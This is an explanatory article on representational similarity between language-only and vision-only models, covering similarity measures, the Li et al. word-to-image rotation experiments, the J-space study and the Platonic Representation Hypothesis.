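# Do language models and vision models share a concept of a dog? Cross-modal representation and understanding

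## The question, and how the insides of two models are compared

A person uses one concept of a dog for both the word and the sight of the animal, so what they read about dogs can help them when they see one. Many artificial intelligence (AI) models have access to only text or only images. A language-only model learns from text, typically by predicting the next word. A vision-only model learns from images, for example by filling in hidden patches of a picture. The question in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* is to what extent the two kinds of model nonetheless share an understanding of dogs. A more cautious question is whether they have anything in common that could play the part a single concept plays in a person.

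Today's leading systems take in both text and images, and Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, already cited GPT-4V and Gemini as examples. Researchers still study models trained on only one kind of data because these show what each kind contributes by itself. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, describe a dispute over whether machines need images at all. If text alone led to the same result, developers might as well train on text, which is easier to obtain. Comparing models trained on different kinds of data also helps rule out a trivial explanation for their similarity. Two models that learn from the same photographs may resemble each other only because both have picked up the quirks of that collection. As Quanta Magazine explains, this is much less likely when one model learned from photographs and the other from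 prose, so a resemblance between them is stronger evidence about the world that both the photographs and the prose depict.

### Embeddings

A neural network is a chain of layers, each made of units, or artificial neurons, that pass numbers to the next layer. When a language model processes the word "dog", each unit produces a number. Researchers choose one layer and record its numbers in order, and this list is the model's embedding of the word. They get a vision model's embedding of a dog photograph in the same way. An embedding often contains thousands of numbers. It can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, or as an arrow from the origin to that point.

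Within one model, these arrows are easy to compare. Two embeddings are similar if their arrows point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In a language model, "dog" is fairly close to "pet", "bark" and "furry" and far from "molasses".

Researchers can extract an embedding from a model in more than one way. A language model produces a separate list of numbers for each piece of a caption. Huh and colleagues averaged these lists, after finding that the list for the last piece alone gave no strong sign of agreement with vision models. A photograph shows one dog in one pose, so representing dogs in general as a single point requires combining many photographs, for instance by averaging their embeddings. Researchers make these choices before deciding how to measure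 similarity, and the choices can affect the result.

### Why a direct comparison fails

Comparing the two lists for "dog" number by number does not work. The lists may differ in length, and even when they don't, the seventeenth number in one network has no particular connection with the seventeenth in the other. Training usually starts from random settings, so chance determines which unit ends up with which role. A programmer could shuffle all the units in a layer, along with their connections, without changing the network's behaviour. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, point out that plugging part of one network straight into another fails even if the two differ only in the order of their units.

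Neuroscientists face the same obstacle when they compare a brain with a computer model, since nobody knows in advance which unit of the model should correspond to which recorded cell. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) addresses this problem, and *Representational geometry* describes the way around it. Researchers measure how far apart the activity patterns for different items are within each system, then compare the two tables of distances rather than the patterns themselves. Similarly, two maps of the same towns can differ in scale and orientation, but the relative distances between towns will show whether they depict the same country. Ilia Sucholutsky, an AI researcher at New York University, described the approach to Quanta Magazine as "measuring the similarity of similarities".

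A model's similarity structure is the pattern of which items it places near to or far from each other. Representational alignment is the degree to which two models' similarity structures agree, and is unrelated to aligning AI with human values. To compare a language-only model with a vision-only model, researchers need images paired with words or captions that describe them. They give the text to one model and the images to the other, then use the pairs to match each text's representation with that of its image.

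### Counting shared neighbours

The simplest comparison looks only at each item's closest neighbours. Take n paired items and a small number k. For item i, let Tᵢ be the set of its k nearest neighbours among the text embeddings and Vᵢ the set of its k nearest neighbours among the image embeddings. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of neighbours in common:

score = (1/n) · Σᵢ |Tᵢ ∩ Vᵢ| / k

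where |Tᵢ ∩ Vᵢ| is the number of items that appear in both sets. The score runs from 0, where no item has any neighbour in common, to 1, where all the neighbourhoods are identical.

Suppose the two models rank wolf, fox, cat, jellyfish and car by distance from "dog" as follows. The rankings are invented for illustration.

| Distance from "dog" | Language-only model | Vision-only model |
|---|---|---|
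| Nearest | cat | wolf |
| Second | wolf | fox |
| Third | fox | cat |
| Fourth | jellyfish | jellyfish |
| Farthest | car | car |

The orders are plausible because people write about dogs and cats together as pets, whereas in a photograph a dog looks more like a wolf or a fox. With k = 2, the neighbours of "dog" are cat and wolf in text, and wolf and fox in vision. The two lists share one of their two neighbours, wolf, so "dog" scores 0.5. The score for the pair of models would be the average of the scores for all six items.

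A score of 0.5 here is only slightly higher than two unrelated models would get on average. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the expected score of two unrelated models is exactly k/(n − 1). An item has n − 1 possible neighbours, so if the models are unrelated, each of its k neighbours in text has a k in n − 1 chance of also being among its k neighbours in vision. For six items and k = 2, the expected score is 2/5, or 0.4. There are ten ways to choose two neighbours for "dog" from the other five items. One matches both neighbours from the text side, six match exactly one and three match neither, so a random choice scores 0.5 or better seven times out of ten. With k = 10 and 1,024 items, the expected score is just under 0.01, so even a score of 0.1 would be well above chance.

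The choice of k relative to n, the number of items, also determines what kind of agreement the score measures. If k were 5 in the example, every neighbourhood would contain all the other items and any two models would score 1. A large k tests coarse structure, such as whether dogs lie apart from cars, while a small k tests fine structure, the arrangement of items within a broad category. The order of the neighbours doesn't affect the score, so "cat, then wolf" counts the same as "wolf, then cat". Some variants divide by a different number. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, give one that divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours in the two models combined. In the example there are three distinct neighbours (cat, wolf and fox), so "dog" would score 1/3. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only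 if both use the same formula.

### Comparing the whole table

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses the distance between every pair of items. Six items have fifteen pairs, and n items have n(n − 1)/2. The researcher lists the distances for the language-only model, lists those for the vision-only model in the same order of pairs, and calculates the correlation between the two lists. This is usually Spearman's correlation, which replaces each distance with its rank (smallest, second smallest and so on) and so depends only on the ordering. A result of 1 means the two orderings are identical, and 0 means they have no tendency to agree.

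The distances from "dog" in the table above are only five of the fifteen, but they show how the measures can disagree. Jellyfish and car hold the same rank in both columns, wolf and fox each differ by one place, and cat differs by two. Spearman's formula gives 1 − (6 × 6)/(5 × 24) = 0.7, whereas random orderings would average 0. Most of that 0.7 comes from the jellyfish and the car, which both models place far from dogs. A set with many obviously different things can therefore produce a fairly high RSA score from coarse structure alone. One remedy is to calculate RSA within a single category.

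The other widely used measure over a whole set is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for neural networks. In its standard form it begins by subtracting the average embedding from every embedding, in each model separately. It then fills a table K for the text side, where the entry Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of embeddings i and j (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results), and a table L for the image side. The score is

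CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

with each sum running over all pairs i, j. As *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) puts it, this is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, as if each table were itself one long arrow. It runs from 0 to 1.

CKA uses the sizes of the entries rather than their ranks, so the directions along which the embeddings vary most dominate the score. If embeddings spread ten times as far along a direction that separates animals from vehicles as along one that separates dogs from wolves, the animal–vehicle direction contributes entries a hundred times as large. Koepke and colleagues therefore treat a high CKA score as a sign of shared coarse structure, and RSA as a test of the full ordering.

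Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even between models that had learned from the same kind of data. They switched to shared neighbours because they considered CKA too strict, since it may not matter whether two models agree on how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. That is reasonable, but it means that choosing a measure is partly deciding what counts as agreement. They report in their appendix that the results between vision and language vary with the measure.

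### What a score needs beside it

Chance affects the other measures too, in ways that are harder to correct with a formula. Gröger and colleagues show that the CKA score of two unrelated models rises with the length of their embeddings relative to the number of items, so wider models can look more alike than they are. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs of layers, and the best of 768 chance scores will be higher than a typical one. Deeper models have more pairs, so this search raises their reported scores more.

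They correct for this by breaking the pairing. They shuffle the image embeddings but not the text embeddings, so that the caption about a dog may now be paired with the photograph of a car, and calculate the score again. Repeating this many times shows what scores the measure gives when no relationship exists. They set a real score to 0 if it does not exceed nearly all the shuffled ones, and stretch the rest of the scale so that perfect agreement remains 1. If the reported figure is the best match over all layers, each shuffled run must also search all the layers and keep its best match.

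A comparison also needs an upper reference point. Two good vision models do not agree perfectly with each other, and neither do two good language models. The score that two good models of the same kind reach with each other is the same-modality ceiling. A score between a vision-only and a language-only model is best judged by how close it comes to this ceiling, rather than by how far it exceeds chance. As Koepke and colleagues note, identical representations would agree at every neighbourhood size, so a score can be many times the chance level and still reflect only partial, coarse agreement.

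### Moving one space onto the other

The measures so far compare tables and leave the embeddings alone. Other measures look for a mapping that carries one model's embeddings onto the other's, a division that *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) uses to sort the field. The strictest common version is orthogonal Procrustes, which permits only rotations and mirror reflections. Let X be the table of text embeddings, with one row per item, and Y the matching table of image embeddings, with the average already subtracted from each and both brought to the same overall size. The Procrustes distance is

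min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖

where Q ranges over all rotations and reflections, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In words, it is the mismatch that remains after the best possible rotation. If the embeddings differ in length, *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) suggests filling up the shorter ones with zeros, or reducing both to a common number of dimensions.

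A rotation leaves every distance between items unchanged. If the best rotation leaves no mismatch, the two models therefore have exactly the same similarity structure (up to overall size), and the converse also holds. Klabunde and colleagues note that even when the match is imperfect, the Procrustes distance equals the Bures distance between the two similarity tables.

Looser mappings can stretch and shear the space as well as rotate it. The standard example is the general linear map, and ordinary regression finds the one that fits best. This extra freedom makes it harder to tell representations apart. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure unchanged by all invertible linear maps gives the same result for every representation with at least as many dimensions as items (provided no item's embedding is a linear combination of the others). With 1,000 numbers per embedding and 500 items,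 a linear map can carry almost any set of points exactly onto any other, including random ones. A good fit to the items used for fitting is then no evidence that the representations are similar, so the map must be tested on new items.

A related test, model stitching, checks whether the receiving model can use the mapped embeddings. The researcher takes the early layers of one network and the late layers of another, trains a small connecting layer between them, and measures how much worse the combination performs than the original. Bansal and colleagues argue that stitching ignores irrelevant differences that CKA penalises. For example, appending a thousand random numbers to every embedding would lower CKA, but a connecting layer could discard them. But stitching may also succeed when the representations differ. In *Model Stitching* (2023), Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues stitched small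 image networks together at layers far apart in depth and still obtained high accuracy in some cases. They suspect that the connecting layer had found different representations that happened to produce similar results, rather than recovering the ones the later layers normally receive.

### Three claims to keep apart

The claim that two models "represent dogs in the same way" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another.

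The weakest kind of match is translation, in which a reasonably simple map, fitted on some pairs, carries a new item's embedding in one model close to the matching embedding in the other. This shows that the information needed to find the match is present and accessible, but it reveals little about how each model arranges its items. Suppose one model places "dog" at (0, 0), "wolf" at (1, 0) and "cat" at (0, 2), so that the wolf is the dog's nearest neighbour. If a second model has the same layout with the horizontal axis stretched by a factor of three, the wolf is at (3, 0) and the cat is nearest. The two layouts translate into each other perfectly, but the dog's nearest neighbour is different in each. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that representations can match exactly, in its sense, and still score low on raw CKA, one of the usual similarity measures, because rescaling or duplicating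 some features changes the balance among them. Translation can also work in only one direction. A photograph may contain everything needed to find the word "dog", but the word does not contain the colour of that dog's coat.

Having the same similarity structure is a stronger claim. It requires the two models to agree on which items are near each other, and if they agree exactly, a rotation can translate one model's representations into the other's. In practice, agreement comes in degrees, and models can agree on coarse structure but not on fine structure. In the six-item example, both models place dogs far from cars but disagree about cats and wolves.

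Having the same concept requires more than having the same similarity structure. A similarity structure records only relations among items, and the same table of distances could in principle describe six animals or six towns, so the table alone doesn't make any of its rows about dogs. It also doesn't determine what a model does with a row. Klabunde and colleagues stress that networks with seemingly similar representations can still produce different outputs. What else a concept requires depends on one's theory of concepts. Some theories don't even require an exact match, since two people can disagree about whether a dog is more like a wolf or a cat and both have the concept of a dog. The claim that two models share a concept is stronger in the sense that no score described here could establish it without further argument.

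Most early work on these measures compared vision models with one another. Bansal and colleagues contrasted a "snowflakes" scenario, in which every trained network is different inside, with an "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks are alike, as happy families are in the first line of Tolstoy's novel. Their stitching results favoured the second, since image networks trained with human labels and those trained without them could exchange layers with little loss of accuracy. Huh and colleagues later found the same tendency across 78 vision models, where the more capable models resembled each other more closely. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis extends the idea to networks that learn from different kinds of data.

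## Mapping photographs onto words with a small dictionary

The idea that text and images might lead to the same representation bears on an older argument about meaning. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system that learns only from text cannot learn what words mean, however well it predicts the next word. They define meaning as a mapping from expressions onto what speakers intend to communicate about the world. Text supplies the expressions but gives no independent evidence of the intentions behind them, so a language-only model has no way to learn what the expressions map onto.

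### The octopus and the unlabelled photographs

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two people, A and B, live on separate desert islands and talk through an underwater cable. An octopus that is good at statistics taps the cable, but it cannot visit or observe the islands. Once it has learned to predict B's replies, it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Bender and Koller allow that this could work for a while, since much of the conversation is small talk, which only has to be coherent. But the octopus is unlikely to succeed when the topic is A's actual surroundings.

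A stricter version of the story adds pictures. A language model learns from English text, and the same system also trains on a very large collection of photographs that have no labels and no connection to the text. The training on images can take any form as long as it involves only images. The system then receives a photograph and a question, such as how many of the dogs in it are jumping. Or it receives Kim's comment on the picture, "What a cute dog", and has to say what is cute. On Bender and Koller's view, it cannot answer, because nothing in its training links the word "dog" to the dogs in the photographs.

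In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2024) test this version of the argument. They take it to assume that a language model's representations are unrelated to a vision model's. If the two have a similar structure, a simple map could place the embedding of Kim's photograph near that of the word "dog". Li and colleagues conclude that the argument fails if researchers can align the two kinds of model with little or no supervision.

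### From an average photograph to a word

Jack Merullo and colleagues had already connected the two kinds of model in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022). They passed a vision model's embedding of a picture through a single linear map and fed the result to a language model whose weights they left unchanged. The language model produced a relevant caption. This is good evidence of translation, since one linear map was enough to put information about a picture into a form the language model could use. It is weaker evidence about similarity structure, because a general linear map can change the distances between embeddings.

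Li and colleagues restrict the mapping to rotations and reflections, as in orthogonal Procrustes. Their pictures come from ImageNet-21K, a large collection of photographs that people have sorted into categories. They run each category's photographs through a vision model and average the embeddings, so that lemons, for example, become a single point. For each of the category's names, they collect sentences from English Wikipedia that contain it, run them through a language model and average the name's embeddings. *Implications of the Convergence of Language and Vision Model Geometries* (Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard, 2023), an earlier version of the study, used up to 200 photographs per category and up to 15 sentences per name.

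The vision models were trained on ImageNet-1K, a smaller collection with 1,000 categories. The 2024 version leaves those categories out of the main test, so a good score cannot come from them. It also drops a general name whenever the set includes names of its subtypes. A word such as "dog" would drop out, because the set includes names of particular kinds of dog. This leaves 5,942 categories with 7,194 names. The experiment therefore tests how the two kinds of model arrange thousands of more specific things, and provides only indirect evidence about the concept of a dog.

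About 70% of the categories serve as the dictionary, the paired data from which the researchers fit the rotation. The best rotation has an exact solution. Let A be the table of image embeddings and B the table of word embeddings, with one column per pair. Singular value decomposition splits the product BAᵀ into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations (possibly with a reflection) and Σ only stretches along the axes. Leaving out the stretch gives the answer:

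Ω = UVᵀ

When two models' embeddings differ in length, Li and colleagues shorten the longer ones, keeping only the directions along which they vary most. The language model OPT-30B's shortened embeddings keep 84% of their variance when paired with the vision model ResNet152, and 76% when paired with the vision model MAE-Huge. The rotation therefore matches the vision space to most, but not all, of the variation in the language space.

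For each remaining category, the researchers rotate the average photograph into the language space and list the nearest words. They search 79,059 candidates, made up of 13,460 category names and 65,599 other English words. If the dictionary contained apples and bananas, for example, a hit would mean that the average photograph of a lemon lands near the word "lemon". They repeat the procedure with five random divisions of the categories and average the results.

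The 2023 version describes a correction in how it finds the nearest word. In spaces with many dimensions, a few points turn up among the nearest neighbours of a great many others. To keep such "hubs" from crowding out the right answer, it scores the match between a rotated photograph x and a word y as

2 cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y)

Here r(x) is the average cosine between the photograph and its nearest words, and r(y) is the average cosine between the word and its nearest photographs. A word that lies close to almost every photograph has a high r(y), which lowers its score.

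### How often the right word turns up

Li and colleagues tested 14 vision models and 14 language models, designed between 2015 and 2023. The vision models belong to three families. ResNet models learn to classify photographs from human labels, and SegFormer models learn from labels for both whole photographs and parts of scenes. MAE models (masked autoencoders) learn to fill in hidden patches of photographs and use no labels. The language models are BERT, GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA-2, and the largest has 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training).

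With the best pair, ResNet152 and OPT-30B, the right name was among the 100 nearest words for 64.1% of the categories. The nearest word was exactly right for about one in twenty. For how often the right name was among the 10 nearest words, the text of the 2024 version gives both "up to one in five" and "around 1/3". The 2023 version used a larger dictionary that included the ImageNet-1K categories, and its tables give 30% to 37% for this pair, depending on how much the photographs of a category vary.

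Three baselines show what the procedure would score without any shared structure of interest.

| Method | Exact word | Within 10 words | Within 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of words | 0.0015% | 0.015% | 0.15% |
| Only word length and frequency | 0.0032% | 0.013% | 0.61% |
| OPT-30B with its words shuffled | 0% | 0.012% | 0.11% |
| ResNet152 and OPT-30B | about 5% | see above | 64.1% |

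The random baseline is about 0.0015%, which is the average number of names per category, 1.2, divided by the vocabulary size, 79,059. Li and colleagues used the length-and-frequency baseline to check whether the map could succeed by picking up superficial regularities. People may often photograph the things they often mention, and long words may tend to name complicated objects. This baseline replaces each word's embedding with just two numbers, its length and its frequency. The shuffled baseline shows that a rotation produces hardly any hits when the two arrangements are unrelated.

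None of these baselines separates coarse from fine structure. Li and colleagues say that the nearest 10 words roughly cover synonyms and grammatical forms of one word, while the nearest 100 correspond to a coarse semantic class. If each group of related words contained about 156 words, a map that always found the right group but picked at random within it would place the correct word among the nearest 100 in 64% of cases. It would find the exact word only 0.6% of the time, but the actual rate is about 5%. Unless the groups differ greatly in size, the map must also preserve some of the order inside them. Exact matching is also a harsh standard, since a picture of a car can be mapped to "automobile" and count as a miss.

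Some of the closeness in these neighbourhoods has little to do with meaning and may reflect how the words are written. Li and colleagues list neighbours with similar spellings, such as "palm" and "palais". Language models process words in fragments, so words that begin alike may end up close together. There is no reason for a vision model to place palm trees near palaces. Such neighbours take up places in the list of 100 and probably make the task harder.

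ImageNet categories are nearly all nouns, so the researchers also tested a set of 1,690 words that includes verbs and adjectives. They fitted the rotation on nouns alone and tested it on the verbs and adjectives. With ResNet152 and OPT-30B, the right word was among the nearest 100 for 61% of the verbs and 57% of the adjectives. The search covered only the 1,690 words, and the chance level was just below 8%. The nearest word was correct for none of the verbs and fewer than 1% of the adjectives, so the rotation carried over from nouns only coarsely.

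### Which words are easy to find

Words with several meanings are much harder to match. For ResNet152 and OPT-30B, the hit rate within 100 words was 57.2% for names with one meaning and 25.4% for names with four or more. This gap is likely because the experiment represents each word by its average embedding across Wikipedia sentences. Some sentences containing "crane" may be about the bird and others about the machine, so their average may match neither, while the photographs show only one or the other. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured how much a word's embedding varies between sentences. The hit rate was 67.6% for the third of words that varied least and 43.7% for the third that varied most.

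The method also matches common words less well than rare ones. The same pair of models found 64.0% of the names outside the 100,000 most frequent words, but only 24.7% of those within the top 10,000. Common words tend to have more meanings, but Li and colleagues report the effects of frequency and multiple meanings separately, so their tables don't show how far one explains the other. The headline figure mostly reflects rare words, because nearly two thirds of the roughly 2,160 names in a typical test lie outside the 100,000 most frequent words and fewer than 100 lie within the top 10,000. "Dog" is a common word with several meanings, the kind that the method matches least well.

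Larger language models score higher within each family. The 2023 version gives detailed figures for ResNet152. The following hit rates within 100 words are for the third of categories whose photographs vary least.

| Language model | Parameters | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Tiny | 4.4 million | 27% |
| BERT-Large | 340 million | 58% |
| GPT-2 Base | 124 million | 16% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 61% |
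| OPT-125M | 125 million | 50% |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.7 billion | 69% |
| OPT-30B | 30 billion | 72% |

Both versions of the study describe the growth as roughly logarithmic and report no sign of levelling off, but the trend in these figures is less clear. Going from 6.7 to 30 billion parameters added only two points. GPT-2 Base and OPT-125M are almost the same size but score 16% and 50%, so something other than size, such as the training text, must account for most of that gap. Larger vision models improved the scores only slightly.

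One secondary finding reversed between versions. In 2023, categories with more varied photographs were easier to match for the largest MAE model, which surprised Li and colleagues. In 2024, they took the embeddings from a different part of the model, among other changes, and the most varied categories became slightly harder to match, at 54% against 57% for the least varied. The overall agreement remained, but the reversal shows that a detailed pattern can depend on where researchers take the embeddings from.

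The dictionary can also be much smaller. Li and colleagues report that 297 pairs, or 5% of the set, already gave hit rates well above chance. That is a weaker result than 64.1% would be, and this test may have used fewer candidate words. They put the chance level within 100 words at just under 2%, which fits about 6,000 candidates better than 79,059. With 297 pairs, a rotation can be fixed in at most 297 directions of a space that has up to 2,048. This partial rotation still helps with new categories, which suggests that the two models agree along a fairly small number of important directions.

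### Does the dictionary answer Bender and Koller?

At the end of the 2023 version, Li and colleagues wrote that if someone showed the octopus an orange and a banana, it would recognise a lemon with a probability of 70%. That overstates the experiment, because the rotation came from thousands of pairs and "recognise" meant that the right word was somewhere among the nearest 100. The 2024 version omits the sentence and says that the results seem to challenge the case of the unlabelled photographs.

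Li and colleagues read Bender and Koller as assuming that language-only and vision-only models have unrelated representations. The hit rates are strong evidence against that assumption, but Bender and Koller's argument does not need it. Their system has no connection between its text and its photographs. A dictionary provides one, and its pairs had to come from someone who knew both the words and the pictures. A defender of the argument could accept that the two kinds of representation are arranged similarly and still hold that the system cannot find out which photograph goes with which word.

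The reply to this defence is that a system may be able to work out the pairing from the similar arrangements alone. If dogs hold a distinctive position among photographs and "dog" holds the corresponding position among words, the right pairing is the one that makes the two arrangements fit, and the system could in principle search for it. Li and colleagues tried several algorithms that work without any pairs, and all of them failed. When they started the search from a good rotation with added noise, the algorithms recovered as long as the noise stayed below a certain level. They infer that enough random restarts would eventually succeed, but their experiments do not show this.

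These results do show that a person needs to supply far fewer pairs than the system can then match. The rotation brings thousands of new categories near their names, although the pairs used to fit it included none of those categories. That is difficult to explain if a language-only model contains nothing that corresponds to how things look. Whether this correspondence is enough for the model's words to refer to those things depends on what reference requires.

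### Comparing what a word does inside a model

The models in Li and colleagues' study are old by 2026 standards. A newer comparison, Murphy and Brostow's *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (November 2026), also fits a rotation between models but applies it to something other than embeddings. Murphy and Brostow note that most earlier work compares how models respond to inputs, and they ask whether changes to models' internal states also affect their outputs in similar ways.

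A language model ends by giving every word a score. Leaving aside some rescaling, the score is the dot product of the numbers in the final layer with a fixed list u that belongs to the word. If someone slightly changes one number in an earlier layer, many numbers in the final layer change in response. The Jacobian is the table of all these rates of change. The rates depend on the text that the model is processing, so Murphy and Brostow average them over 256 passages, which gives an average table J. The vector for a word is then

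v = Jᵀu

A word's vector is the direction in which a small change at an earlier layer most raises the word's score, at that point in the text or later. The vectors of all the words form the model's Jacobian space, or J-space.

For example, suppose a layer has two numbers. Raising the first by 1 raises the first number of the final layer by 2, and raising the second by 1 raises the second number of the final layer by 0.5. If the list for "dog" is (1, 1), its vector is (2, 0.5), so the best way to make the model more likely to produce "dog" is to raise mainly the first number. An image classifier also ends with scores, but for categories instead of words, so each category has a vector too.

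Murphy and Brostow first compared 23 language models of up to 32 billion parameters. In the late layers, the J-spaces of models from different families reached a CKA score of 0.78, against 0.002 for shuffled words. The fixed lists u alone gave 0.64, so much of the agreement is already present in them. The researchers then fitted a rotation on 6,000 words, used it to carry the vector of a new word from one model into another, and added the result to the second model's internal state. This also changes the scores of other words. Adding the vector for "dog", for example, should raise the score of "puppy" more than that of "carburettor". These side effects resembled those produced by the second model's own vector, and the rotation performed 92% as well as the best general linear map.

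In their most striking demonstration, they took Llama-3.1-8B, which has learned only from text, subtracted its vector for "dog" from its vector for "elephant", and rotated the difference into Qwen3-VL-2B, a joint model that answers questions about pictures. When they added the result to the part of Qwen3-VL's internal state that represents a photograph of a dog, the model answered "elephant". They also tested pictures made of two photographs side by side, changing the internal state for only one half. Across four language models, the answer changed for that half alone in 92% of tests. Because the effect is specific to a place in the image, the vector is probably not just forcing a word into the answer. But Qwen3-VL learned from images paired with text, so the result is weak evidence about what images alone contribute.

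For that reason, Murphy and Brostow also tested 19 image classifiers that had never processed text and had learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 numbered categories. They fitted a rotation on fewer than 600 category names and tested it on 120 others, after removing close relatives of the test categories from the fitting set. In all 437 pairings of a classifier with a language model, rotating a vector from either model into the other raised the score of the right category or word. On average, a vector from a language model multiplied the odds of the right category over a typical other category by about 20.

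The classifier's own vectors had a far larger effect. Measured in logarithms of the odds, the rotated vectors from language models achieved 23% of it, and 20% in the opposite direction. Because the scale is logarithmic, the gap in the odds themselves is wider than these percentages suggest. The imported vector multiplied the odds by about 20, and the classifier's own vector by several hundred thousand. Sibling categories shared about two thirds of the imported effect, so a push towards one kind of dog would largely be a push towards similar animals in general. The right category rose more than all its siblings in 47% of tests, where chance would give 29%. Like Li and colleagues' results, these show clear agreement on coarse structure and weaker but real agreement on fine structure.

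Moving from embeddings to J-space did not bring language and vision closer together. When Murphy and Brostow fitted the map on the classifiers' ordinary embeddings instead, it achieved 26% of the effect of the receiver's own vector in one direction and 44% in the other. J-space does add evidence about how models use their representations, because a vector taken from one model can change what another model does, which comparing distances cannot show.

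### The world, or people's view of it

Li and colleagues argue that any similarity between language and vision models must arise because both model the world. They reason that the two kinds of model learn from independent sources, at least when the vision model uses no labels, and that "the only common source of bias is the world." Alternatively, the common source could be people, who take the photographs, choose the categories and write the text, and may introduce the same biases into all three.

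Language enters a vision model most directly through labels. The image classifiers in both studies never process the word "spaniel", but people sorted their training photographs by such words, and the classifiers learn to reproduce that sorting. Murphy and Brostow describe their classifiers as text-free, which is true of the input, but the categories come from words.

MAE is a cleaner case because it learns only to fill in missing patches. With OPT-30B, the largest MAE model reached hit rates of 54% to 57% within 100 words, depending on how varied the photographs were, while ResNet152 reached 58% to 71%. The models differ in design as well as in their use of labels, so the gap is not an exact measure of the labels' effect. Still, most of the agreement remains without labels. Li and colleagues also tested CLIP, a joint model that learns from images with captions. On the set that mixes nouns,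 verbs and adjectives, its best version found the exact word 39% of the time, against 7% for MAE and 5% for ResNet152. CLIP had much more training data than the vision-only models, so the comparison isn't fair to them, but it suggests that training directly on language would leave a much larger trace than the one in MAE.

Murphy and Brostow tested DINOv2 and DINOv3, vision models that learn without labels, by attaching a simple classifier to each. The models' embeddings agreed with those of language models, but their J-spaces did not appear to. The mutual nearest-neighbour score for J-space was 0.140, below the 0.174 that the researchers obtained after replacing the trained layers with random ones, and larger models scored lower. Murphy and Brostow conclude that agreement in J-space seems to require a model trained all the way through to a meaningful output, such as a category or a word.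 Because people define those outputs, human categories may partly explain why models agree on how internal changes affect the output, even if embeddings can agree without them.

MAE learns without human categories, but even its test relies on them, because Li and colleagues average its embeddings over photographs that people have placed in the same category. The averaging determines which points are compared but not where they lie relative to one another, so it cannot create the agreement by itself. The experiment therefore tests whether human categories have similar arrangements in the two models, and leaves open whether MAE would form such categories on its own.

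People's choices also shape the photographs. MAE learned from ImageNet-1K, a collection of pictures that people took because the subject seemed worth photographing and that others then selected to illustrate categories. Dogs in such photographs tend to appear with people, on lawns and on sofas, and writers mention dogs together with the same things. A vision model and a language model could therefore arrange concepts similarly partly because people photograph and write about the same combinations of things. The length-and-frequency baseline rules out the simplest version of this explanation, in which the models share only information about which things are common and which are rare, but it does not rule out the influence of people's habits of grouping certain things together.

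The text also depends on vision, because most people who write about dogs have seen them and describe how they look and what they resemble. A language-only model therefore learns from many second-hand reports of visual experience. This makes its agreement with a vision model less surprising and weakens the claim that the two have independent sources. The agreement is still informative, since the reports are about real animals.

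A direct test would use images that no one composed or selected, such as footage from automatic cameras, or groups of things for which people have no common name. If agreement between the models fell sharply on such material, human selection would be a large part of the explanation. Neither Li and colleagues nor Murphy and Brostow ran such a test. Their results support the view that the two kinds of model have a common source, and since MAE was trained without labels, that source is not just the labels. The results do not show whether the source is the world as a whole or only the parts of it that people choose to photograph and describe.

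## Captioned pictures from Wikipedia and the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues believe the common source is the world itself. According to their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, networks that learn from different data are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces." Reality here means the events that produce the data, such as a dog running across a lawn, and a statistical model of it captures how likely those events are, separately and together. A photograph and a written description are two partial records of the same event. If predicting either kind of record well requires learning how the events are related, networks should become more alike as they improve, whether they learn from pictures or text.

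The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world outside only from the shadows it casts on a wall. In Huh and colleagues' version, the networks are the prisoners, photographs and text are the shadows, and the real world is the world outside the cave.

The hypothesis is that vision and language models agree more as they become more capable, so showing that they agree is not enough to support it.

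### The Wikipedia experiment

To test this, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. They calculated the mutual nearest-neighbour score, with k = 10, between every layer of one model and every layer of the other, and kept the highest score.

The language models came from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA. The vision models varied in size and came from five groups: classifiers trained on human labels, MAE, DINOv2, CLIP, and CLIP models further trained for classification.

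Huh and colleagues ranked the language models by how well they predicted ordinary web text. Their measure was bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. Better predictors need fewer bits. Agreement with vision models rose roughly linearly as the language models improved, and better vision models also agreed more with language models. The agreement scores reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1.

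CLIP's vision models agreed with the language models more than the vision-only models did, as one would expect, since CLIP was trained on captions. Training them further to classify images lowered that agreement, likely because a classifier only has to name the main object and can ignore much of what a caption mentions.

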